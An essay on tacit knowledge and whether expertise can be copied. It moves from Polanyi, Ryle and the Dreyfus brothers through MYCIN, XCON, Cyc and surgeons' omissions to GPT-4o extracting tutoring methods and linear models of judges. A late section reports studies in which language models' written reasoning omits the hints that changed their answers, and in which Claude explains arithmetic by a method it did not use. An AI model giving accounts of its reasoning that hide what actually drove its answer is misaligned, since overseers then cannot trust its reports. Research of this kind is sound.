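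Collins came to the subject by studying laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s. He found none that had succeeded from written instructions alone. They needed contact with people who had already built one. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he divided what such people know into three kinds. Some of it they could put into words but haven't, because they are secretive or don't realize that others need it. Some is in the body, like balancing on a bicycle. The rest belongs to a society. Riding a bicycle through traffic, for example, requires knowing what other road users expect, which differs from one city to another.

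Collins thought machines could in principle take over bodily skills, since a machine can balance a bicycle by calculation. He was much more doubtful about social knowledge, which he believed people get only by living in a society. Language models challenge that view. They have never ridden a bicycle through a city, but they have trained on vast amounts of text in which people deal with one another, and they can vary a letter to suit its reader. Collins's distinction is still useful for deciding what to test. When the investors at Bridgewater relabeled news articles as "relevant but uninteresting", they were applying their firm's own standard, and a model imitating them would need to apply it to new kinds of stories.

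### Do language models know how?

Recent writers on language models disagree partly because they draw on different parts of these theories. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that the models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. Davies's sense is narrower than Polanyi's. Roughly, a system tacitly knows a rule if the same internal state causes its behavior in all the cases the rule covers. Block's machine would fail this test because it has a separate entry for every conversation. Davies thought neural networks would fail too, but Budding argues that some features of language models' architecture satisfy his conditions. Her claim is about what these models can acquire, so researchers would still have to examine the inside of a particular model to find out whether it had acquired a particular skill.

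*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) draws on Ryle to credit language models with "intellectual powers" because, it argues, such powers consist in carrying out complex, rule-governed performances and not in possessing hidden rules from birth. Ryle did reject hidden rules, but he also required the performer to detect and correct lapses, and he wouldn't have called a clock intelligent just because it was complex. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) goes further and treats any algorithm as written know-how that a machine executes. Ryle would presumably have credited the programmer instead. His objection has less force against the systems that paper discusses, which extend their code whenever a test reveals something new about the world.

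On the skeptical side, *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that knowing how and knowing that can occur separately in language models in a way they usually don't in people. A model can explain its answer fluently whether or not the explanation matches the processing that produced the answer. This undermines one of Ryle's tests, which treated a marksman's advice to his neighbor as a sign that the marksman could shoot. A language model's advice is weaker evidence of skill because the model has trained on a great deal of other people's advice. This is a reason to distrust what a model says about its skill, but a model that explains itself badly may still perform well.

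Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, so further experiments may never settle whether "know-how" is the right word. The answer may also be a matter of degree. Ryle held that a person can partly know how to do something, and Piñeros Glasscock, in *The Puzzle of Learning by Doing and the Gradability of Knowledge-How*, argues that know-how must come in degrees because otherwise nobody could learn to cook by cooking.

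A fish plant can judge a grading app before philosophers agree on what knowing how is, because much the same evidence matters under each of their theories. Matching past grades is weak evidence, since a drilled seal, a lookup table or a man relaying chess moves can match past performances. The evidence is much stronger if the app copes with a new camera or an unfamiliar species, and grades better after someone points out a mistake. Ryle would count this adaptability as the skill itself. An intellectualist would take it as a sign that the app's method really is a way to grade tuna, and Block would take it as a reason, though not proof, to think that the app isn't just repeating stored answers.

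## Why did writing down experts' rules fall short?

In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers tried to store expertise in computer programs called expert systems by asking experts for their rules. These programs were a practical test of a version of Ryle's claim about facts and skill.

The best-known advocate of writing down experts' rules was Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford. His program DENDRAL worked out a molecule's structure from the output of a mass spectrograph, which measures the masses of the molecule's fragments. His best-known critics were two brothers at Berkeley, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the engineer Stuart Dreyfus. Their paper *From Socrates to Expert Systems* quotes Feigenbaum as saying that professionals do almost all their thinking by reasoning, and that experts differ from beginners in having built up rules of thumb. If so, a computer with the same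 rules should do at least as well as the expert, since it never forgets one.

### How to build an expert system

In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) described the knowledge engineer, a new kind of professional who turns a specialist's knowledge into a program. The engineer interviews the specialist, writes the answers as if-then rules and runs the program on test cases. When the program gets a case wrong, the specialist explains what the rules left out, the engineer adds or changes a rule, and they try again.

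MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating serious infections. One of its rules went roughly like this:

IF the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), is rod-shaped, and grows without oxygen, THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

The 0.6 is the strength of the evidence, on a scale where 1 means certainty. Another rule pointed to *Bacteroides* with a strength of 0.7 if the patient had a primary blood infection, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria had probably entered through the gut.

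MYCIN chained such rules together by working backward. To identify an organism, it searched for rules that concluded what the organism was, then checked whether their conditions held. If one condition was that a blood infection was primary, it searched for rules that could establish that, continuing until it reached facts that only the doctor could supply. If both *Bacteroides* rules applied, MYCIN combined them as 0.6 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.88, so the second rule closed 70 percent of the remaining gap to certainty. A doctor who doubted the advice could ask the program to justify it.

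### MYCIN against the specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the program on meningitis, an infection around the brain that doctors often have to treat before they know which microbe is causing it. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written case summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received, put all the prescriptions into one format and sent them to eight specialists elsewhere, who didn't know that one of the prescribers was a program.

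These judges rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65 percent of the time. The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5 percent, the patients' actual treatment got 57.5 percent and the student got 30 percent. The best faculty member was two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN, so the study is better evidence that the program matched the specialists than that it beat them. MYCIN and the hospital's own doctors never failed to cover a treatable microbe, while the student failed three times. But the doctors did this by prescribing several broad-spectrum drugs at once. In six of the eight cases where they gave two or three drugs, one or none would have been enough.

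Yu and colleagues attributed the result partly to thoroughness. MYCIN checked every risk factor in its rules and could not overlook a rare disease. In one case, the patient had had headaches and other symptoms for a week before coming to the hospital, and MYCIN used this subtle clue to tuberculous meningitis.

Ten cases is a small sample, and the judges often disagreed. For one patient, MYCIN recommended penicillin, as did four of the judges, but the other four wanted a second drug as well and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. MYCIN also benefited from summaries written by doctors who had already examined the patients and decided what to include.

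### Ten thousand special cases

Getting rules out of experts was slow, and Feigenbaum came to see it as the field's bottleneck. He said that an expert "doesn't always know exactly what it is he knows about his domain." When he suggested a rule, the expert would agree, then add that anyone who had seen enough patients, rocks or chip designs would know it wasn't really true. At that point, Feigenbaum complained, knowledge "threatens to become ten thousand special cases." Experts can also be wrong about how they make decisions, so even a confident answer might produce a bad rule.

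A program with good rules could still fail just outside the area they covered, a weakness that critics called brittleness. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, gives an example. If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would have died long before then. A doctor would know to treat the diarrhea, but MYCIN had no rule for that and could not detect that one was missing.

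The rules also left out the reasons behind them. William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN, argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that the program's rules rested on models of disease that it did not contain, which made them harder to understand and modify. For example, one rule excluded tetracycline for children under eight but did not give the reason, which is that the drug can permanently stain growing teeth. A doctor who knows this might still prescribe tetracycline to save a child's life, but a program that has only the rule has no basis for making that exception.

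### The cost of staying current

Writing the rules was often the easier part. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose from many components, and some orders included incompatible parts or left out essential ones. Technical editors checked the orders by hand. After many failed attempts to automate this work, DEC turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who built an expert system that the company called XCON. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy and was saving an estimated $25 million a year, according to the teaching notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

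But DEC's products kept changing. *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's insider account, reports that XCON had about 750 rules when it arrived in 1980 and could configure many of the orders it received, but needed more work before the company could depend on it. DEC's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain it themselves. XCON grew to 2,500 rules within a few years and later, by some estimates, to 6,000. Wright (1993) cites DEC's estimate that 40 to 50 percent of the system's product knowledge changed each year. If the rules changed at the same rate, a system of 6,000 would have needed about ten rewritten every working day.

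Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC set up a training program for maintainers, with 14 weeks of classes followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. XCON had relieved one shortage of skilled people but created a shortage of maintainers, who had to work out how to configure each new machine and write that down before XCON could do it.

XCON was still one of the great successes. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) blamed flamboyant terms, including "expert system" itself, for helping create unrealistic expectations. About a decade later, the Dreyfus brothers wrote that nearly all the companies selling such systems had gone out of business.

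### Do experts have rules to report?

The Dreyfus brothers thought the interviews had failed for a deeper reason, which was that experts don't follow rules at all. In their account, an adult who learns a skill from an instructor goes through five stages. Learning to drive is one of their examples:

1. A novice applies rules to features that anyone can recognize, such as shifting into second gear at ten miles an hour.
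2. An advanced beginner also uses cues that are hard to put into words, such as the sound of a straining engine, and learns them from examples.
3. A competent driver has too many cues to attend to, so they choose a goal and concentrate on what matters for it. On an exit ramp, they work out whether they are going too fast and then what to do about it.
4. A proficient driver feels that they are going too fast, but still has to decide whether to brake or just ease off the accelerator.
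5. An expert simply slows down.

Stuart Dreyfus, in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, compares the novice to a computer following a program, whereas the expert has learned to tell apart a huge number of situations and respond to each. By one estimate, a chess master can distinguish about 50,000 types of position. If this account is right, Feigenbaum's ten thousand special cases were the expertise he was looking for.

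When an interviewer presses an expert for rules, the expert will recall the ones they learned in school and no longer use. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) wrote that this returns the expert to the level of a beginner or "advanced beginner". A program built from those rules may outdo a human beginner because it is fast and makes no slips, but they thought it would be competent at best.

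The fire commanders in Klein's study fit the top of this scale, since they mostly recognized what to do without comparing options. So does Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. In an experiment, Stuart Dreyfus had him play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second, and Kaplan still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. He can't have had much attention left for conscious reasoning, but he might have been using rules unconsciously. Feigenbaum thought practice "compiles" rules in this way, so that we can tie our shoes without thinking about the steps. The brothers found this very implausible but admitted they couldn't prove it wrong.

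MYCIN fits less well with their claim that expert systems are never as good as experts, since its ratings were at least as good as those of Stanford's specialists. Hubert Dreyfus (1998), in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, attributed such successes to the programs working in narrow areas where they didn't need common sense. That fairly describes the meningitis test, but it also implies that written rules can match experts when someone else has narrowed the task enough.

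### Writing down common sense

Many AI researchers agreed that their programs lacked common sense, but thought they could write that down too. In 1973 Marvin Minsky of MIT proposed storing everyday knowledge in "frames". A frame describes a typical situation, such as a child's birthday party, and has slots for the details, which the program fills with normal assumptions until it learns otherwise. A program with a birthday frame might assume there was a cake. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988) reports that Minsky had hoped a few hundred thousand facts would be enough, but later told a reporter that AI was one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

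Douglas Lenat made the most determined attempt. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand, including obvious facts such as that dead people don't buy things. He worked on it until he died in 2023, when it contained tens of millions of facts and rules. Cyc had some commercial uses, but it never gave a program an ordinary person's understanding of everyday life.

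The Dreyfus brothers had predicted this kind of trouble because they thought common sense was mostly know-how. A child who has played with water for years knows how it behaves without having a theory of liquids. They argued that people who try to write such a theory end up with rules that take more common sense to apply, or with formulas too complicated for any child to be using. A computer might still be able to use those formulas, but Cyc's history suggests that writing them by hand is a poor way to give it common sense.

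### Does the critique apply to models that learn from examples?

A model can learn from an expert's decisions without anyone interviewing the expert, so it doesn't matter whether the expert has any rules to report. If expertise consists of telling apart thousands of special cases, training on thousands of cases seems like a sensible way to copy it. The Dreyfus brothers saw this, and they welcomed neural networks as an approach that didn't assume every skill has a theory behind it. By 1988 neural networks were popular again after almost two decades of neglect.

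But they pointed out that a network also has to generalize, which means treating a new case like earlier cases of the same type, and that examples alone don't determine what counts as the same type. The National Research Council's *Modeling Expertise* (1991) describes a similar problem for a human trainee. An expert finds a warning light flashing, a dial off and an alarm sounding, so he checks the power supply, swaps a circuit board and resets a gauge. The trainee might conclude that each symptom has its own remedy, or that the three symptoms together indicate one particular fault and the three actions fix only that fault. Both conclusions fit everything the trainee saw, but they could lead to different repairs on a machine whose alarm is silent.

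People tend to agree on which generalizations are reasonable. Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought this was because we have similar brains, bodies, needs and emotions, and grow up in a shared culture. A network's designer can rule out unreasonable generalizations in advance, but the network then depends on the designer's intelligence and won't adapt to contexts the designer didn't plan for. They argued that a network could generalize as we do on its own only if it shared our needs, desires and emotions, and had a humanlike body that could be injured.

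In 1992 they illustrated the danger with a story they called a legend. The army trained a network to tell photographs of woods with partly hidden tanks from photographs of the same woods without tanks. The network also did well on photographs the researchers had held back from each set, but it failed completely on a new batch. The original tank photographs had been taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

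Current language models usually interpret an ambiguous request as a person would, on almost any subject, even though they have no humanlike body and their design is very different from a brain's. The claim that a network would need such a body has therefore not held up. A model asked whether a birthday cake can be left in a hot car for the afternoon will probably mention the icing, though nobody wrote it a rule about icing. It seems to have learned much of our sense of relevance from text, in which millions of people have shown what they consider worth mentioning.

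Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggested in 1992 that human experts generalize in similar ways because they learned the same basic concepts before experience refined their skills. They thought a neural network would need a similar grounding, and that nobody knew how to provide it. Training on general text now seems to provide much of it. The models that learned to sort management research by journal tier had this grounding, which may be why 4,479 examples were enough.

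Their doubts about learning from examples have held up better. They warned that two networks could agree on every training case and still respond differently to new ones, because of details such as their initial settings. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google found a milder version of this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained several networks to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random choices made during training. The networks scored about the same on ordinary test photographs, but their scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

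## How reliable are experts' explanations of their own decisions?

Builders of expert systems needed experts to explain their decisions. A company can train a model on past decisions without such explanations, but it may still want them for teaching apprentices, checking what the model relies on or adding to the training data. The value of these explanations depends on whether people can observe their own reasons or only guess at them.

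### The identical stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people mostly guess at the reasons for their own decisions. In one experiment, which they presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked to explain their choice, nobody mentioned position. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

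Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by picking a cause that seems plausible, not by remembering how they made it. Someone choosing from a row of stockings, for example, might cite the feel of the fabric rather than the pair's place in the row, because its place doesn't seem like a plausible reason to prefer it. On this view, people's explanations are sometimes correct, but only because the real cause happens to be obvious.

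An older experiment they describe is closer to expert work because it involved solving a problem. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Some people had also seen a useless hint, a weight twirled on a cord, before the real one. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the real one hadn't.

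These experiments show that people can sincerely give the wrong reason, but they don't show how often experts do. The shoppers had no good reason to report because the stockings were identical, whereas a tuna wholesaler compares fish that differ. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticized Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research as selective and argued that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted.

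### What thinking aloud can capture

Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* that the accuracy of a report depends on what the researcher asks for and when. In their model, people can report whatever they are attending to because it is in short-term memory, which holds only a few items at a time. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head will probably notice 315 (7 times 45) on the way to 765 and can report it then. If the researcher asks an hour later, the person may have forgotten the 315 and have to work out what they must have done.

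Asking people for their reasons can produce inaccurate answers even without a delay, because they may never have had a reason in mind. Ericsson and Simon thought this explained the inaccurate reports that other researchers had found. They recommended asking people to say what they are thinking while they work, and leaving the theorizing to the researcher. If a person mentions an intermediate goal without prompting, that is good evidence that they had one, and much stronger evidence than if they only say yes when asked. Ericsson and Simon also thought that questions about a specific event get more reliable answers than questions about how someone generally works, which favors methods like the interviews Klein's team used with fire commanders.

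In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked while doing a task with people who did it silently. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on how well people did, but people who had to describe or explain their thinking did better than those who worked silently. Having to explain a decision can change how someone makes it, so the explanation may not describe what they would otherwise have done.

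This supports thinking aloud as a way to study people without disturbing them, but a transcript can still leave out a lot. Ericsson and Simon expected this, because as people practice a skill, its intermediate steps stop passing through short-term memory and can't be reported. An adult who adds 3 and 4 just gets 7. Recognizing something familiar also happens too fast for people to report how they did it. A fire commander thinking aloud might therefore say that a fire is in the basement without being able to say which cues led to that conclusion.

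The National Research Council describes how the mathematician Alan Schoenfeld taught students by solving problems aloud. In one problem, he wanted to know how an equation's solutions change when its coefficients are reversed. He tried simpler and simpler equations until he saw a pattern in the simplest kind. For example, 2x + 6 = 0 gives −3, while 6x + 2 = 0 gives −1/3, its reciprocal. He had also looked at the solutions to a slightly harder equation, but dismissed them because he saw nothing that would generalize. A student could learn from this to try simpler cases, but could not learn how Schoenfeld knew which results were worth pursuing.

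### What surgeons leave out

Surgeons often teach by explaining an operation as they perform it, so researchers can count what they leave out. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera. All three were known as outstanding teachers, and the researchers told them to think out loud and be as thorough as possible. The researchers then used cognitive task analysis, a family of methods that includes detailed interviews about each step and decision in a task. From these interviews they listed 26 essential steps and 16 decisions, then compared the list with what the surgeons had said while teaching.

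The surgeons mentioned 46 to 61 percent of the steps, but explained how to do only 26 to 50 percent. They described 25 to 43 percent of the decisions, which included judging how hard they could push the instrument without hurting the patient. A resident who watched the procedure might not learn how the surgeon knew when to stop pushing.

In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012), four trauma surgeons described from memory how to insert an emergency shunt, a temporary tube that keeps blood flowing through a damaged artery in the leg. According to the abstract, they omitted nearly 70 percent of the necessary decision steps. The figure covers only decisions, for four people and one procedure. It doesn't establish the common claim that experts leave out 70 percent of what they know when they describe a task,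 and it isn't an estimate of how much of an expert's knowledge is tacit.

Another small study shows that how much experts seem to leave out depends on what the researchers count. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports that three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening into the windpipe through the neck, left out 73 percent of the decisions, 71 percent of the clinical knowledge, and 51 percent of the actions. Across all 46 items on the list, they left out about 60 percent.

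Experts sometimes leave out things they can explain. When interviewers asked the surgeons to describe the cricothyrotomy, they gave about 20 of the 46 items on average without prompting and about 31 with prompting, so the omission rates include some knowledge that is easy to recover. The rates also miss any cue that no surgeon could describe, because researchers build the lists of items from what surgeons say in interviews.

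The knowledge that interviewers do recover seems to be useful. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, interviewed six trauma surgeons about the cricothyrotomy and turned their answers into teaching materials. They randomly assigned 26 medical students and surgical residents to learn from these materials or from the usual ones. Surgeons then watched the trainees perform the procedure on a model, without knowing which group each trainee was in. Trainees taught from the interviews averaged 17.75 points out of 19, compared with 15.14 for the others.

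This comparison was biased toward the new materials because the scoring checklist came from the same interviews. The groups also had different instructors, and the instructor who taught from the interviews had taken part in them. The groups did not differ significantly on a separate knowledge test. Still, the result is a reason to interview experts carefully before giving up on their explanations.

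### Can a model explain experts better than they can?

Another way to get explanations is to have a language model study what experts do and write down the method. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this at the University of Minnesota with math tutoring. They used real conversations in which a child in first to fifth grade had just made a mistake, each paired with a novice tutor's reply and a reply that an expert teacher wrote later. In one, a student says that Mike has ten cookies left after eating three of his four. The novice praises the attempt and awards a point, while the expert suggests drawing four cookies and erasing three.

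The researchers gave 320 of these conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract the expert teachers' thinking process. The model listed eight steps. The second was to acknowledge the student's effort, the fourth was to ask probing questions, and the last was to end with encouragement. The researchers compared this list with a framework that another team had developed from interviews with four expert tutors. The framework has three steps, each with a menu of options: identify the type of error, choose a strategy and decide what the strategy is for.

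In the first experiment, GPT-4o used each kind of guidance to reply to mistakes in 122 new conversations. It also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful, caring and human they sounded, and the researchers averaged the three scores. In the second experiment, 456 people with no experience of tutoring math each read one kind of guidance or none, then replied to five mistakes. The researchers measured how far these replies fell short of the experts' in usefulness and caring. The table also includes two other lists that GPT-4o wrote, one without seeing any conversations and one that had to have three steps.

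| Guidance | Model's gain over no guidance | Novices' gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.843 |
| Framework from interviews | 0.470 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o's list, no conversations | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| GPT-4o's list, 320 conversations | 0.716 | −0.088 |
| GPT-4o's list, 320 conversations, three steps | 0.623 | 0.463 |

The list drawn from conversations beat the interview framework by 0.246 points when the model used it and by 0.517 points when novices did. Novices using the list scored about as well as the experts. The conversations helped, since the list GPT-4o wrote without them did no better than the framework. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the model extracted knowledge from the experts' behavior that the experts had struggled to put into words.

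However, the gains were mostly in tone. Novices who used the list scored 0.818 points closer to the experts on caring than those who used the framework, but the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant in either experiment. The first step on the list is to acknowledge the student's effort, and about 60 percent of the novices' replies opened with something like "Great job". Experienced tutors could presumably have told an interviewer that children need encouragement. The framework also includes encouragement, but only as one of many options.

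The format of the guidance may explain much of the rest. When GPT-4o had to fit what it learned from the same 320 conversations into three steps, novices did no better with its guidance than with the interview framework. So a list of concrete instructions written by an interviewer might also have beaten the framework. Cho and colleagues also tried using a Georgia college's tutor-training page, which gives general advice on correcting students. GPT-4o scored as well overall with this advice as with the list drawn from conversations, though its replies scored 0.404 points higher on usefulness with the list.

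The scores are also open to doubt. Cho and colleagues asked eight experienced tutors to rate some of the replies, and their ratings agreed well with GPT-4o's on caring (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would be perfect agreement) but less well on usefulness (0.54). Scoring with Grok, another company's model, gave similar results. But GPT-4o scored the experts' own replies only about 0.04 points higher than the replies it wrote without guidance. A scale that barely separates the two is a poor test of whether someone has acquired the experts' knowledge, and nobody measured whether the children would have learned more.

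The experiments don't show that expert tutors think in those eight steps. The list is a theory of their behavior, and it might help novices even if it is wrong about how the experts think.

### When a model gives the reasons

A company could ask its experts to write a reason beside each decision and train a model on both. Written reasoning can be very effective training material, but it doesn't have to be correct to help. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Dacheng Li and colleagues trained a language model on about 17,000 long worked solutions, mostly in mathematics and programming. Training only on solutions that reached the wrong answer lowered the model's accuracy by 3.2 percent, while shuffling or deleting steps lowered it much more.

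Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University found a more extreme case in *Beyond Semantics* (2025). They trained small models to find paths through mazes, using a record of each search as the written reasoning. Models trained on records from other mazes did about as well as those trained on the right ones, and sometimes better. Search records are very different from a surgeon's explanation, so this doesn't mean that experts' reasons are useless. But greater accuracy after adding experts' reasons doesn't by itself show that the reasons were true or that the copy uses them.

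Models' accounts of their own decisions have the same weakness as people's. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a version of the stockings experiment on language models. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored one answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning the model wrote before answering mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Both models date from early 2025, and later ones may do better or worse.

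Researchers can also look inside a model, which they can't do nearly as well with a surgeon. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed the last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. The model had learned both to add and to explain addition the way people do, but its explanation didn't describe the method it had used.

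A copy trained on a wholesaler's grades and written reasons could end up the same way. It might grade a fish by the lighting in the photograph, then give the wholesaler's usual explanation about the fat.

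## Can a copy match or beat an expert by a different method?

A tuna-grading app could use a quite different method from the wholesaler's and still agree with him on almost every fish. It could even be right more often than he is. Psychologists began to work out how this is possible in the 1960s, using linear models as their copies of experts. A linear model multiplies each piece of information by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

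### Two formulas for one judge

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, explained why even a perfect copy may not work as the expert does. Suppose a psychologist rates people from two test scores, X and Y, and this formula predicts the ratings:

rating = X + Y

A second formula predicts them equally well:

rating = √(X² + Y² + 2XY)

The expression under the root is (X + Y)², so the two formulas give the same answer for positive scores. But the first takes one addition, while the second takes several multiplications and a square root. We can't tell from the ratings alone which formula, if either, describes how the psychologist reached them.

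Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, so a chemist who analyzes only their composition will describe them identically. Optical tests reveal that their crystal structures differ. Aragonite can slowly turn into calcite, and mineralogists call the result a paramorph of aragonite. Like the chemist's formula, a paramorphic model of a judge is accurate and useful for prediction but does not establish the underlying structure.

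This didn't trouble Hoffman, who thought a scientific model didn't need to resemble the process inside the judge. But it can matter a lot to someone who replaces the judge with the model, because the second formula still gives a positive rating when X + Y is negative. A copy trained only on positive scores might contain either formula, and its owner wouldn't know which until a negative score turned up. The same is true of a copy that relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the expert's answers in the training data but isn't a reason for them.

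Hoffman also compared his models with the judges' accounts of how they weighed the information. Two judges each rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information, then divided 100 points among the nine to show how much weight they had given each one. A linear model predicted the first judge's ratings almost perfectly, once Hoffman allowed for the judge's inconsistency, but the judge's points differed considerably from the model's weights for three of the nine. The model for the second judge predicted the ratings less accurately, but that judge's points were closer to the model's weights.

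Another of Hoffman's examples, Psychologist D, rated people's sociability from eight scores on a personality questionnaire. In a long interview, D explained that he looked for overall patterns. Some scores mattered mainly when they were extreme, and certain pairs mattered only when both scores were high or both were low. Hoffman described a formula with these features, and its predictions correlated at 0.88 with D's ratings. A plain weighted sum of the eight scores did slightly better, at 0.91. D had also overestimated how much the pairs counted. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, though he warned against concluding much from one person. The first formula may also have misrepresented what D meant. By Hoffman's own argument, the success of the weighted sum doesn't show that D was adding up scores.

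### Removing the expert's bad days

A simple formula that predicts an expert's judgments might also be more accurate than the expert. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tested this with data from the psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only the patients' scores on 11 scales of a standard questionnaire. Goldberg could check the ratings because hospitals and clinics had diagnosed every patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Meehl had picked this task because psychologists believed the diagnosis depended on complicated patterns among the scales, which a weighted sum of the scores should handle badly.

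Goldberg fitted a linear model to each psychologist's ratings, without using the actual diagnoses. He then measured the accuracy of the psychologists and their models by the correlation with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. An equation from what psychologists call the lens model breaks a judge's accuracy into parts:

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

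The terms, with Goldberg's averages, are:

- Rₑ (0.46) is how well the best possible linear model predicts the diagnoses.
- Rₛ (0.77) is how well a psychologist's linear model predicts that psychologist's ratings.
- G (0.68) is how closely the psychologist's model agrees with the best possible one.
- C (0.08) is how well the part of the ratings that the psychologist's model misses matches the part of the diagnoses that the best model misses.

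The first half of the equation comes to 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77, or about 0.24. The second half comes to 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or about 0.05. Their sum is 0.29, close to the typical psychologist's actual accuracy of 0.28. The two differ slightly because the inputs are rounded averages.

When the model replaces the psychologist, Rₛ becomes 1 because the model always gives the same rating to the same scores, and the second half of the equation disappears. That leaves G × Rₑ, or 0.68 × 0.46, which is about 0.31. The model gains about 0.07 by applying the psychologist's weights consistently and loses about 0.05 by dropping whatever was useful in the ratings but didn't fit a weighted sum.

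Psychologists are inconsistent because they get tired, bored, ill or distracted, and Goldberg pointed out that such random error can only lower their accuracy. His models were more accurate than the psychologists they copied in 86 percent of cases, though usually by a small margin. When he built the models from only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate 72 percent of the time.

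| Source of the ratings | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical psychologist's model | 0.31 |
| Model of the 29-person panel | 0.33 |
| Average of the 29-person panel | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate model of any one psychologist | 0.43 |
| Simple formula for the diagnoses themselves | 0.44 |

Goldberg also averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient. This panel scored 0.35, compared with 0.33 for a model of the panel. Averaging had already canceled most of the random error, so the model had little left to remove, and it still lost the useful nonlinear part of the panel's judgment. But once a model is built, it can rate patients without an expert, while the panel needs 29 people to rate each one.

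A consistent copy also repeats the expert's mistakes consistently. Goldberg quoted an earlier warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception about a piece of information, a model of them will give that information the wrong weight. Copying can raise Rₛ but does not improve G. The simple formula in the last row of the table did better than any of the psychologists or their models because it was designed to predict the diagnoses themselves rather than anyone's opinion of them.

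### How often do the copies win?

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 papers. People's accuracy averaged 0.55, and the estimated accuracy of linear models of their judgments averaged 0.64. The models' advantage was smaller when the judges were experienced and when they had to work out the relevant information themselves instead of receiving it as numbers.

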